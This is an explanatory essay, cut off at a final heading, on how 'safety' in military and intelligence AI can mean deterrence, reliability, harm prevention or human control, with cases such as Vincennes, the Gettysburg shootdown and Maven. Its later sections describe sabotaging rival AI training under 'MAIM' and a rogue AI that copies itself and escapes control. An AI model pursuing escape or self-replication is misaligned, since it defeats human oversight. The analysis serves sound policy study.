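# What "safety" means in military and intelligence AI: deterrence, reliability, harm prevention and human control

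## What "safety" refers to in military and intelligence AI

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI to find targets, sort intelligence, plan operations, draft documents and, in some weapons, decide when to fire. Nearly everyone involved wants these systems to be safe, but they mean at least four things by the word. Some mean deterrence, in which AI keeps a country safe by making its forces so formidable that adversaries are too afraid to attack. Engineers tend to mean reliability, which is whether a system works as intended and seldom fails badly. Lawyers and humanitarian organisations mean harm prevention, and ask whether people get hurt, including by a weapon that works perfectly. Others mean human control, and call force safe only while responsible people understand it, direct it and can stop it.

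A contract or treaty that promises "safe" AI can fully satisfy one of these groups without addressing another's concerns at all. Their disagreement is easier to follow once the reader knows what kinds of systems are involved.

### The kinds of system

Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. (The department has also been styled the Department of War since September 2025.) The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the software is. With a fully autonomous weapon, the human is "out of the loop". With a supervised one, operators are "on the loop", meaning they watch and can halt an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon,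 such as many guided missiles, engages only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, is an old example of a supervised weapon. In its automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles while the crew can stop it.

Decision support systems recommend targets, assessments or actions and formally leave the decision to a person. The best-known is Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, which processes imagery, video and other battlefield data for commanders. Using Maven, 20 people in a US Army corps did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US regional command was using it by March 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US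 campaign against Iran that month, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

Intelligence analysis comes a step earlier. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's own journal, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating the work of observing and interpreting to people who can do it for them. Maven is an example here too, since it began in 2017 as a project to identify objects in drone video. Until 2026 it belonged to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial images; heise online's *Palantir* describes the order that moved it to the Pentagon's AI office. The same programme has therefore been used for both analysis and targeting, and the boundary between the two depends partly on which office owns the software.

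Governments also buy general-purpose language models from companies that built them for the public. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal. The Department of War release describes a tool for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, on a scale to serve more than 3 million personnel. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok was added the same day and Google's Gemini was already available. A source at OpenAI told Vincent that one use was filling out travel forms. But commercial models also run in classified systems, including Maven. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes a senior official comparing how ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's models perform for Maven's users. A clerk filling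 out a travel form and an officer working on a target list may be relying on closely related software, so it would be odd to call that software safe or unsafe without specifying who is using it and for what.

### Four questions

"Safe" means little until one knows whom a thing is safe for, what it is safe from, what makes it safe and who judges that it is. An army may call a landmine safe because its fuze arms only after soldiers have buried it, so it will not go off in their hands, and because the army's own munitions testers have approved it. A farmer who ploughs the field ten years later would answer all four questions differently.

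The same questions separate the four senses of safety in military AI.

| Sense | Safe for whom? | From what? | By what means? | Who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The state that has the system, its people and its allies | Attack | A threat that the adversary believes | The adversary, by attacking or holding back |
| Reliability | Users, their own side, anyone near a malfunction | Failure and unexpected behaviour | Design, testing, monitoring, repair | Engineers, testers and the officials who accept the remaining risk |
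| Harm prevention | Anyone the system could kill, injure or wrong, above all civilians | Harm, including harm from a system that works as designed | Law, limits on targets and uses, precautions | Military lawyers, courts, investigators, the people affected |
| Human control | People exposed to force, and those who must answer for it | Force that no responsible person understood, chose or could stop | Time, information and authority to decide; a way to halt the system | Commanders, legislators and the public, who often disagree |

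The last column probably causes the most trouble, because a test laboratory can certify a radar but not that a foreign government is afraid.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing would-be attackers that they will fail or lose more than they gain. A weapon can therefore deter them only if they know about it and believe its owner would use it. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, defines safety itself roughly as deterrence.

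The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. It forbids attacks on civilians, and it forbids attacks on military targets when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A lawful strike can still kill enemy fighters and civilians.

Test and evaluation checks whether a system meets its specification and does its job in realistic conditions. Official documents often use the term TEVV, which adds verification and validation. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, and for new tests when the system changes, for example through continued learning.

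### Who decides what is tolerable

Engineers have a standard definition of safety, and some critics accuse AI developers of redefining the word. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

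A safe system still has risks under this definition. Its makers have found the hazards and reduced the risk from each to a level that somebody accepts, preferably by designing the hazard out, failing that by adding guards, and only then by giving the user instructions. ISO/IEC advise standards writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers take it as a promise that nothing will go wrong.

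Safety then depends on which risks count as "tolerable". The guide defines tolerable risk as the level of risk accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and it lists other considerations, including what is achievable, what the product has to do and what it costs. None of these determines a number, so a person or a committee has to choose one.

Letting a society's values set the acceptable level of risk works well enough for a lawnmower, because the people at risk belong to that society and can complain, sue or buy a different lawnmower. But the people most exposed to a mistaken weapon strike usually live in another country and have no say in how many mistakes the weapon's owner tolerates. Weapons also do harm on purpose, so the guide's definition of harm does not by itself distinguish a malfunction from a success. Military engineers deal with this by concentrating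 on accidents, which is sensible for their job but leaves others to judge the intended harm.

Intelligence agencies face a version of the same choice. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes CIA Director John Ratcliffe as saying in mid-2026, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." Engineers would agree, because no approach is risk-free under the Guide 51 definition. But his statement leaves open how much risk the agency should accept, and on whose behalf.

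### Safety, security and translation

In English, "safety" usually concerns accidents and unintended harm, while "security" concerns hostile acts. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, base their definitions on this difference of intent and illustrate it with a message sent down a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that the receiver can detect errors caused by noise. An enemy could corrupt the message just as badly but also compute a new checksum to match the altered text, so protecting against an enemy requires a code that depends on a secret key.

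Safety and security overlap. Hijacking a self-driving car is a security breach that becomes a safety failure if the car crashes. Lin and colleagues also note that the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed survey of the science, counts malicious use as a safety matter. Of the four senses, deterrence fits their scheme worst, because it is entirely about hostile acts and so belongs under security by their test. Some people still call it "safety", which matches ordinary speech, since people who expect an invasion say they don't feel safe.

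Many languages use one word for both safety and security. German has *Sicherheit*. French often uses *sécurité*, and the French title of Guide 51 translates "safety aspects" as "aspects liés à la sécurité". The Chinese word is *anquan*, and Sheehan (2024) warns in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that its meaning can range from catastrophic AI accidents to the cybersecurity of models and the policing of politically sensitive content. Some translators write "safety/security" when the context doesn't show which is meant.

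The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and English translations often don't make clear which is meant. In July 2024 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party called for oversight systems "to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the Party's own English version. Sheehan offers a more direct translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which leaves out the promise to ensure safety. Because the clause follows items on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, he concludes that it refers to large-scale threats to the public and has little to do with censorship. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, uses *anquan* in both its title and its first principle, but the English text translates it as "safety" in the title and "security" in the principle.

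Different meanings of "safety" can lead to different readings of the same commitment. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, published a pledge in Chinese and English, and the English version promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, took it as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agree on guarding against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that reading. It compares the pledge with a Chinese standard, drafted with input from ten of the signatories, that requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. The standard lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top of the list.

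That is good evidence of what a company must do to launch a chatbot in China, but weaker evidence of what the signatories had in mind, and China Media Project acknowledges that the companies have varying safety benchmarks of their own. Still, two delegations can sign the same sentence, each with an accurate translation, and take on different obligations. ISO/IEC's advice about helmets seems useful here too. A clause that names the act it forbids will probably keep its meaning in translation better than a clause about safe AI.

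### An aircraft approaches a ship

Suppose a cruiser is patrolling a narrow sea off a hostile coast. Its radar picks up an aircraft that has just left an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The aircraft is heading straight for the ship at five or six miles a minute and does not answer the radio. The ship's air-defence system combines the radar track with the aircraft's identification signals and any other data it has, and a person or a machine must decide whether the aircraft is hostile. If it is, the ship has to fire within about five minutes.

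Warship crews have made mistakes both by holding fire and by firing. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors, according to a Navy history by Hunt and Arevalo (2022). *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy* reports that the ship never fired a weapon in its own defence. Afterwards, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

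Fourteen months later, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on board (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). Vincennes carried Aegis, then the most sophisticated naval air-defence system in the world. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, traces how the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. They picked up a military identification signal, most likely from a fighter still on the ground, and an operator matched it to the airliner. A sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked Flight 655, which was 27 minutes late. The captain then asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, not knowing that the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned 4474 to a distant American jet. He was told that the aircraft was descending,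 because the American jet was, although the airliner was climbing.

Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, endorsed the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed". He noted that the sensor data were accurate and that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, a task that was "still a matter for human judgment". He also wanted its displays improved, which suggests that he saw some shortcomings in the design itself.

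The problem continued after the 1980s. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, with the latest version of Aegis, fired at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link and identification equipment were failing and that both jets were labeled "unknown". The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes human failures: too little joint training, and too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which roughly means crew members' willingness to speak up.

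Each sense of safety would require something different of the ship. For reliability, the label on the screen has to match the actual aircraft, even in crowded coastal waters and with half the equipment failing. The designers must also plan for enemies. The crew may be unable to tell a faulty transponder, which is a safety problem, from an attacker copying an airliner's signal, which is a security problem.

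Safety as harm prevention includes protecting the passengers, so the crew should keep looking for signs that the aircraft is civilian and warn it in a way that its pilot will hear. Vincennes sent ten warnings on distress frequencies, by Cox's count, but none on the air traffic control frequencies that the airliner's pilot was using. Harm prevention also includes protecting the sailors, so how sure the crew must be before they fire depends on how much harm would come from shooting down an airliner and how much from failing to stop an attack.

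Human control requires a person who understands what the system is showing, has time to question it and can stop the missile. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, someone radioed the ship asking it to stop shooting, but the officer on watch went almost five minutes without ordering a cease-fire.

Deterrence concerns the next pilot who considers an attack, not just this one aircraft. That pilot should be certain that the ship will see him and fire first.

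## Safety as deterrence

Deterrence protects a ship's crew when a hostile pilot stays away because he expects the ship to fire first. Alex Karp of Palantir thinks national safety consists largely of this kind of fear. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2024, he said Americans want to know they're safe, "and safe means that the other person is scared". According to the panel's transcript, the Reagan Foundation's *People's Perspective* (2024), he wants people who take Americans hostage, attack allies or send fentanyl into the country to "wake up scared and go to bed scared". He also ruled out parity with them, arguing that they lack American scruples and would exploit it.

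Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, agreed with most of this but said, "I don't just want people to be scared of us." Karp interjected that he meant enemies. Smith replied that such a sweeping statement would make a fair number of people nervous about whom America counts as an enemy.

A year earlier, Karp (2023) had made a fuller case in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, telling senators that AI could maximise America's "ability to deter foreign threats, and if necessary, defeat them on the battlefield". He also asked for human oversight and realistic testing, and said that better awareness of the battlefield could limit civilian harm. He doesn't dismiss the other senses of safety, but he seems to make them depend on staying ahead. He told Fortune (2026) that he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if China, Russia and Iran were not going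 to build such weapons, but he is certain that they will.

The longest version of this argument is a 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*, by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. It opens with a line from the economist Thomas Schelling, "The power to hurt is bargaining power." In a published extract, Karp and Zamiska credit American military supremacy with helping to prevent war between great powers for "nearly a century". The period is closer to eighty years, and American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea during it. They call for a new Manhattan Project to build AI weapons, and expect software to be "the deterrent of this century", as the nuclear bomb was of the last. In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of the book that Palantir posted in April 2026, they announce the end of the atomic age and the start of "a new era of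 deterrence built on A.I."

Claims like these are hard to check against history because a war that never starts leaves little evidence of what prevented it. In March 2026 Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told reporters that the US had "lost deterrence" and needed to retool its arms industry, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has 'lost deterrence'* (2026). Palantir's leaders therefore cite both the long peace and the failure of deterrence as reasons to buy more weapons. Both claims could be right about different years, but it's not obvious what evidence would persuade them that the US should buy fewer. Current Affairs' *The Fables of Weapons Dealers*, a critique of Karp's remark, points out that Karp sells what he says the country needs, though it accepts that he is sincere. His theory could still be correct, so it is worth examining how a threat deters.

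### What a threat needs

Schelling worked out much of deterrence theory during the Cold War. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) sets out his conditions for deterrence. A state must communicate clearly which act it forbids and what will follow. The threat must endanger something the adversary values, and it must be credible, meaning that the adversary believes the state can and will carry it out. The last condition, which Karp's definition leaves out, is reassurance. The adversary must also believe that it will escape punishment if it complies.

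The two main kinds of deterrent threat are punishment, which means hurting the attacker afterwards, and denial, which means making the attack fail. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles deters by punishment, while air defences that would shoot down most of an incoming salvo deter by denial. Threats of denial are usually easier to believe, because a ship's crew under attack plainly wants to shoot down the missile. A state that launches a nuclear strike to punish another nuclear power invites its own destruction, so an adversary may suspect that the threat is a bluff.

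Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can take steps that make nuclear war more likely without promising to start one, and the other side may back down rather than run the risk. Scholars still disagree about how well this works. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, report that nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on their owner's homeland. But they also cite work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear threats help a state do more than defend itself. Pakistan, for example, sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the change, and sceptics count that as a failure.

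### When fear stops working

A small calculation shows why reassurance matters. Suppose an adversary is deciding whether to attack. Let s be its chance of success, B what it would gain, r the chance of retaliation, C what retaliation would cost it, and V the value of holding back. It attacks if

s × B − r × C > V

Denial lowers s, and punishment raises r or C. In this example, s is 0.5, B is 100, C is 200 and V is 0, which means the adversary neither gains nor loses by holding back.

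| Situation | Expected gain (s × B) | Expected cost (r × C) | Value of attacking | Value of holding back (V) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak threat, r = 0.2 | 50 | 40 | +10 | 0 | Attack |
| Stronger threat, r = 0.3 | 50 | 60 | −10 | 0 | Hold back |
| Stronger threat, but the adversary expects an attack anyway | 50 | 60 | −10 | −30 | Attack |

Raising the chance of retaliation from 20 to 30 percent deters the adversary, as Karp would expect. In the third row, the threat is as strong as in the second, but holding back also looks dangerous, so attacking is again the less bad choice.

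If an unprovoked attack would do the adversary the same 200 in harm as retaliation, V falls to −30 once the adversary sees a 15 percent chance of one. Any chance above 5 percent is enough to make attacking the better choice. If q is the chance of being hit despite holding back, the adversary holds back only if (r − q) × C is greater than s × B. With these numbers, r must exceed q by more than 25 percentage points. A military build-up that raises both r and q by ten points therefore doesn't improve deterrence, even though it frightens the adversary more.

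Fear therefore deters an adversary only when the harm it fears is conditional on attacking. The numbers are invented, and real leaders don't do this arithmetic. They also act on their own estimates of s, r and q, which may be badly wrong. But the conclusion requires only that the adversary compare attacking with holding back.

Karp's remarks at the forum contain both kinds of fear. He said that "something really bad" would happen to people who think about harming Americans, which is a conditional threat. An adversary who wakes up scared and goes to bed scared, whatever it has done that day, has much less reason to behave. *The Fables of Weapons Dealers* makes a similar objection with examples. American soldiers in Vietnam were dangerous to villagers partly because they feared that any of them might be hiding a grenade, and the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba partly because the US had threatened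 to invade. (Political scientists call the general pattern, in which one state's defences alarm another into arming, the security dilemma.)

Karp could reply that he wants to scare only enemies, and that peaceful countries have nothing to worry about. That would be a good reply if the other countries believed it. Smith worried that they might not, and their belief determines V.

### What AI could add

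People who expect AI to strengthen deterrence usually have speed, mass, accuracy or survivable command in mind.

A force that finds targets and strikes back within minutes leaves an attacker less time to exploit surprise, which lowers s and raises r. Lonergan agrees that speed and scale can make threats of punishment more credible, but adds that both can undermine reassurance, because an adversary that backs down at the last moment needs to know that the other side can still call off its strike.

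Mass mostly means large numbers of drones. Karp and Zamiska expect swarms that can find and kill an adversary at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons. Thousands of cheap weapons are also harder to destroy in a first strike than a few expensive ships.

Greater accuracy should strengthen deterrence by improving intelligence, which reduces the misunderstandings that start wars, and by improving targeting, which lets a state threaten what its adversary values most. Lonergan says the first benefit depends on reliable algorithms and data with little bias. But if AI could locate all of an adversary's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the adversary might fear losing its whole arsenal in one strike and be tempted to use it early. Lonergan also cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI may help states deceive each other and keep such weapons hidden, which would preserve nuclear deterrence.

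Survivable command means being able to retaliate after an attack has killed the leadership. The Soviet Union built a system for this, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them and had lost its link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker, who still had to launch the missiles. In 2019, the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the US build its own Dead Hand.

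Lonergan follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that improves other things. It is not a new weapon comparable to the atomic bomb. Using Maven to sort drone video frightens adversaries only insofar as it leads to missile strikes. Nuclear weapons also don't appear to be going away. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, count nine nuclear-armed countries and expect China to go from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. AI will probably change how states find, aim and protect their weapons, while nuclear weapons remain the gravest threat they can make.

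### Showing software without giving it away

Software is hard to show to an adversary without weakening it. A country can test a missile in view of foreign satellites, and the missile will still be hard to stop. But if the country shows its rivals the code that picks its targets, they can look for ways to fool it. Revealing a cyberweapon is an even bigger problem, because the weapon often depends on a flaw that the victim will repair as soon as it learns of it.

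Lonergan thinks secrecy and the opacity of AI make it especially hard to signal a capability by brandishing it. Even the engineers who build a model may struggle to explain why it produced a given output, so a foreign general has little chance of judging what it would do in a war. Schwartz and Horowitz see the same problem with automated nuclear launch, since a state is unlikely to hand over source code to prove that its system exists. The state is also tempted to bluff because an adversary can't easily check.

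States can overcome some of this difficulty by showing results. An exercise or a real campaign reveals how many targets a force can find and hit in a day without revealing how its software works. CSET's figures on how few people Maven needs for targeting also advertise the system's capability to rivals. Schwartz and Horowitz list other ways to make claims about a system credible. Leaders can stake their reputations on public statements, spies may confirm those statements, and a government that has told the truth about earlier systems will find it easier to convince others about the next one. They also think a threat can work even if the adversary sees only a reasonable chance that the system is real.

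Software can probably deter when its effects are visible, such as destroyed targets and intercepted missiles. It will deter much less when the threat depends on a secret its owner can't risk revealing. Even a good demonstration only shows how a system performed against the last enemy, and rivals may hope to be harder to find than that enemy was.

### Experiments on automated threats

A state could also make a threat more believable by taking the decision to carry it out away from people. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, and the other driver knows it. Similarly, a computer programmed to launch nuclear weapons would launch them even if doing so were suicidal.

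Three survey experiments in Britain, with hypotheses registered in advance, tested the idea. In each, respondents read that it is 2030 and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other AI systems will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

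| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened | Willingness to back down | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher: 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
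| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference, about 39% either way | About 9 points higher | No significant difference |

For the second experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz made the wording milder by dropping a sentence that said a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The politicians also read the milder wording, but each answered for both versions of the threat, which gets more information from a small sample.

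Their answers don't fit the simple theory, in which automation makes people back down by persuading them that Russia would carry out its threat. The politicians were more likely to back down when the threat was automated, but they were no more convinced that Russia would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make retreat easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are guesses made after the results came in. The formula above can't represent the first one, because it uses only the average chance of retaliation and leaves out how unsure the adversary is about it.

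The public's answers raise a different difficulty. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO intervened by about 12 points, and the perceived chance of a mistaken strike if NATO did not intervene by about 13. Because r and q rose by similar amounts, the threat should have deterred no better than before, yet opposition to intervening grew. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident may push people to give way. That makes sense if people expect giving way to end the crisis, but less sense if Russia leaves the automated system switched on.

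These are modest effects from a hypothetical crisis. Even with the automated threat, more than 40 percent of the first sample still supported defying Putin. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was active, which removed the difficulty of proving that it exists. In this scenario, fear among the British helped a country that had just invaded its neighbour. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system. They want nuclear powers to ban automated launch by treaty, although they concede that compliance would be extremely hard to verify.

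### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments might also use threats to stop one another from building AI that is too powerful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose such a standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy* and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

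Hendrycks and colleagues start from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose one country is about to build it. Losing control of the system would endanger everyone, and keeping control might let that country dominate everyone else. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project either way, so they will sabotage it, and a government that foresees this won't try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

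The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would start by spying on the developers, then covertly spoil the model's training, for example by corrupting its data or making its chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any country could protect itself. Burying a huge data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not stop a disloyal employee.

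The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the lower steps work by denial. Spoiling a training run makes the attempt fail, and it would harm the saboteur far less than a nuclear war would, so the threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one.

Lonergan has several objections. A state can't easily threaten punishment for crossing a line that nobody can define, and there are no agreed signs that a rival is close to superintelligence. Development might not have a clear threshold, and an army could take years to make use of what a laboratory produced. She also doubts that any threat would deter governments that expected an enormous advantage. The formula supports this doubt. If the prize is worth 10,000 instead of 100, even a one-in-twenty chance of winning it is worth 500, which exceeds the 200 lost to certain retaliation. Sabotage would have to succeed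 almost every time to deter a rival. She accepts that threats to data centres, energy supplies and chips might influence a rival's choices.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer partial answers. They want states to spell out the steps of escalation in advance and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. AI systems that report only whether a site is complying might carry out these inspections. Both measures also provide reassurance, since a government that expected its rivals to bomb its ordinary data centres anyway would gain little by holding back. But a government that holds back must also trust that its rivals are not secretly continuing dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause in AI development because each side would fear the other's hidden work, but their own scheme depends on spies and inspectors to remove that fear.

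MAIM's proponents recommend covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the victim may never notice an attack. That helps slow a project down but is less useful for deterrence, since a government that blames a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A government could also mistake a real bug for sabotage and retaliate. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, add in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI lie or how much an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict. MAIM seems most plausible as a description of why a government might hesitate before openly racing to superintelligence. It is much less convincing as a stable arrangement, because it depends so heavily on each side reading the other's projects correctly.

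### An AI that nobody controls

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system rather than fall behind. They write that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Deterrence might then be useless against the system itself. Generous and colleagues point out that deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. A highly capable AI outside human control may not have those incentives. If it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may not deter it. In the formula, C could be close to zero for a system that loses one copy but has a thousand others.

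The claim that such an AI "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation" may go slightly too far, because the AI is also described as self-preserving and so has something to lose. A threat to destroy every copy might influence it, if people could find every copy. But they would also have to convince it that they would leave it alone if it behaved, and most governments would want to shut down an uncontrolled AI as soon as they found it. An AI that expected this would have little reason to hold back.

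Generous and colleagues recommend measures against rogue AI that don't depend on frightening it. They want researchers to study rogue AI on computers cut off from any network, and governments to have teams and resources ready in case a malicious system escapes control. They would also stop training AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour. They compare such training to giving an enemy one's war plans.

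## How fear and speed can cause the war they are meant to prevent

Although a rogue AI may be impossible to frighten, governments frighten easily, and the main objection to safety as deterrence is that a frightened government may attack. It may strike first because it expects an attack anyway, or because a faulty sensor reports one that isn't real. Its weapons and the enemy's may also react to each other faster than anyone can check what is happening.

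### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis explained how it works in a 1978 article. A country might buy missiles because it feels threatened. Its neighbour can't tell why, assumes the missiles are for an attack and buys some too, which convinces the first country that its fear was justified. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later assessment of Jervis's article, this process can lead states into war even when their basic goals are compatible.

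Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when other states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Each condition may or may not hold, so there are four possible situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Most dangerous: a state that only wants to be safe has to prepare to attack, so it looks like an aggressor | Suspicion remains, but a neighbour's build-up is less threatening |
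| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | Attacking may pay, but peaceful states can show what they are by what they buy | Safest |

Military AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Software that recognises missile launchers in satellite images can warn of an attack or guide a first strike. A drone swarm might defend an island or help invade one, and a software update could change its role without any change that foreign satellites could see. Rivals can still learn something from a system's range, numbers and location, since short-range interceptors around a capital would be of little use in an invasion.

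It is less clear whether AI favours the attacker. Cheap drones can stop an advancing army as well as support one, and AI may help states hide their weapons as well as find them. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also challenges the usual view that a bigger offensive advantage is always worse. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much stronger, worst somewhere in the middle, and slightly better than that when offence is much stronger, although war is then likely.

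### Striking first out of fear

How sure a state must be of an attack before it strikes first depends on how much it gains by not waiting.

Let F be what a war would cost a state that strikes first, S what it would cost if the enemy strikes first, and p the chance that the enemy is about to strike. Waiting costs p × S on average, and attacking costs F for certain, so attacking looks better when

p > F / S

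If F is 80 and S is 100, the state has to be more than 80 percent sure that an attack is coming before striking first makes sense. Suppose AI helps it find most of the enemy's missiles, so that it could destroy them on the ground. F might fall to 30, and the state would then need to be just over 30 percent sure. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has a reason to think the other more likely to strike. That raises p for both, although neither wanted a war. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out a leader's horror at starting a nuclear war, but it shows why a better way of finding missiles can be dangerous even when a peaceful country has it.

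AI can raise the risk of war even if it doesn't work. In 2018 the US research organisation RAND brought experts together to discuss AI and nuclear war. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports their concern that faster analysis of more sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable, and push them into drastic steps. A government would struggle to prove whether or not it had such a system.

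### When machines react to machines

If two automated defences face each other, one side's response can trigger the other's. A person might notice that the first shot was a mistake, but only with enough time to check. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI-enhanced conventional weapons add to this danger because states mix their nuclear and non-nuclear forces. An attack on a command post that serves both could look like the start of a nuclear war, and faster weapons leave less time to find out whether it is.

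*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame that tested some of these ideas with human players. The players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give them. They used these settings to signal resolve, and the systems' speed then led to unintended escalation. Giving up control makes a threat stronger but also makes conflict harder to avoid, as it does for a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

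Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm things down. The game can show how escalation could happen, but one exploratory game can't show how often it would. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargame players also tend to act more readily than real leaders. Players may feel that they are missing the game if they wait, even in situations where a president might be very glad that nothing happened.

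### A false alarm in 1983

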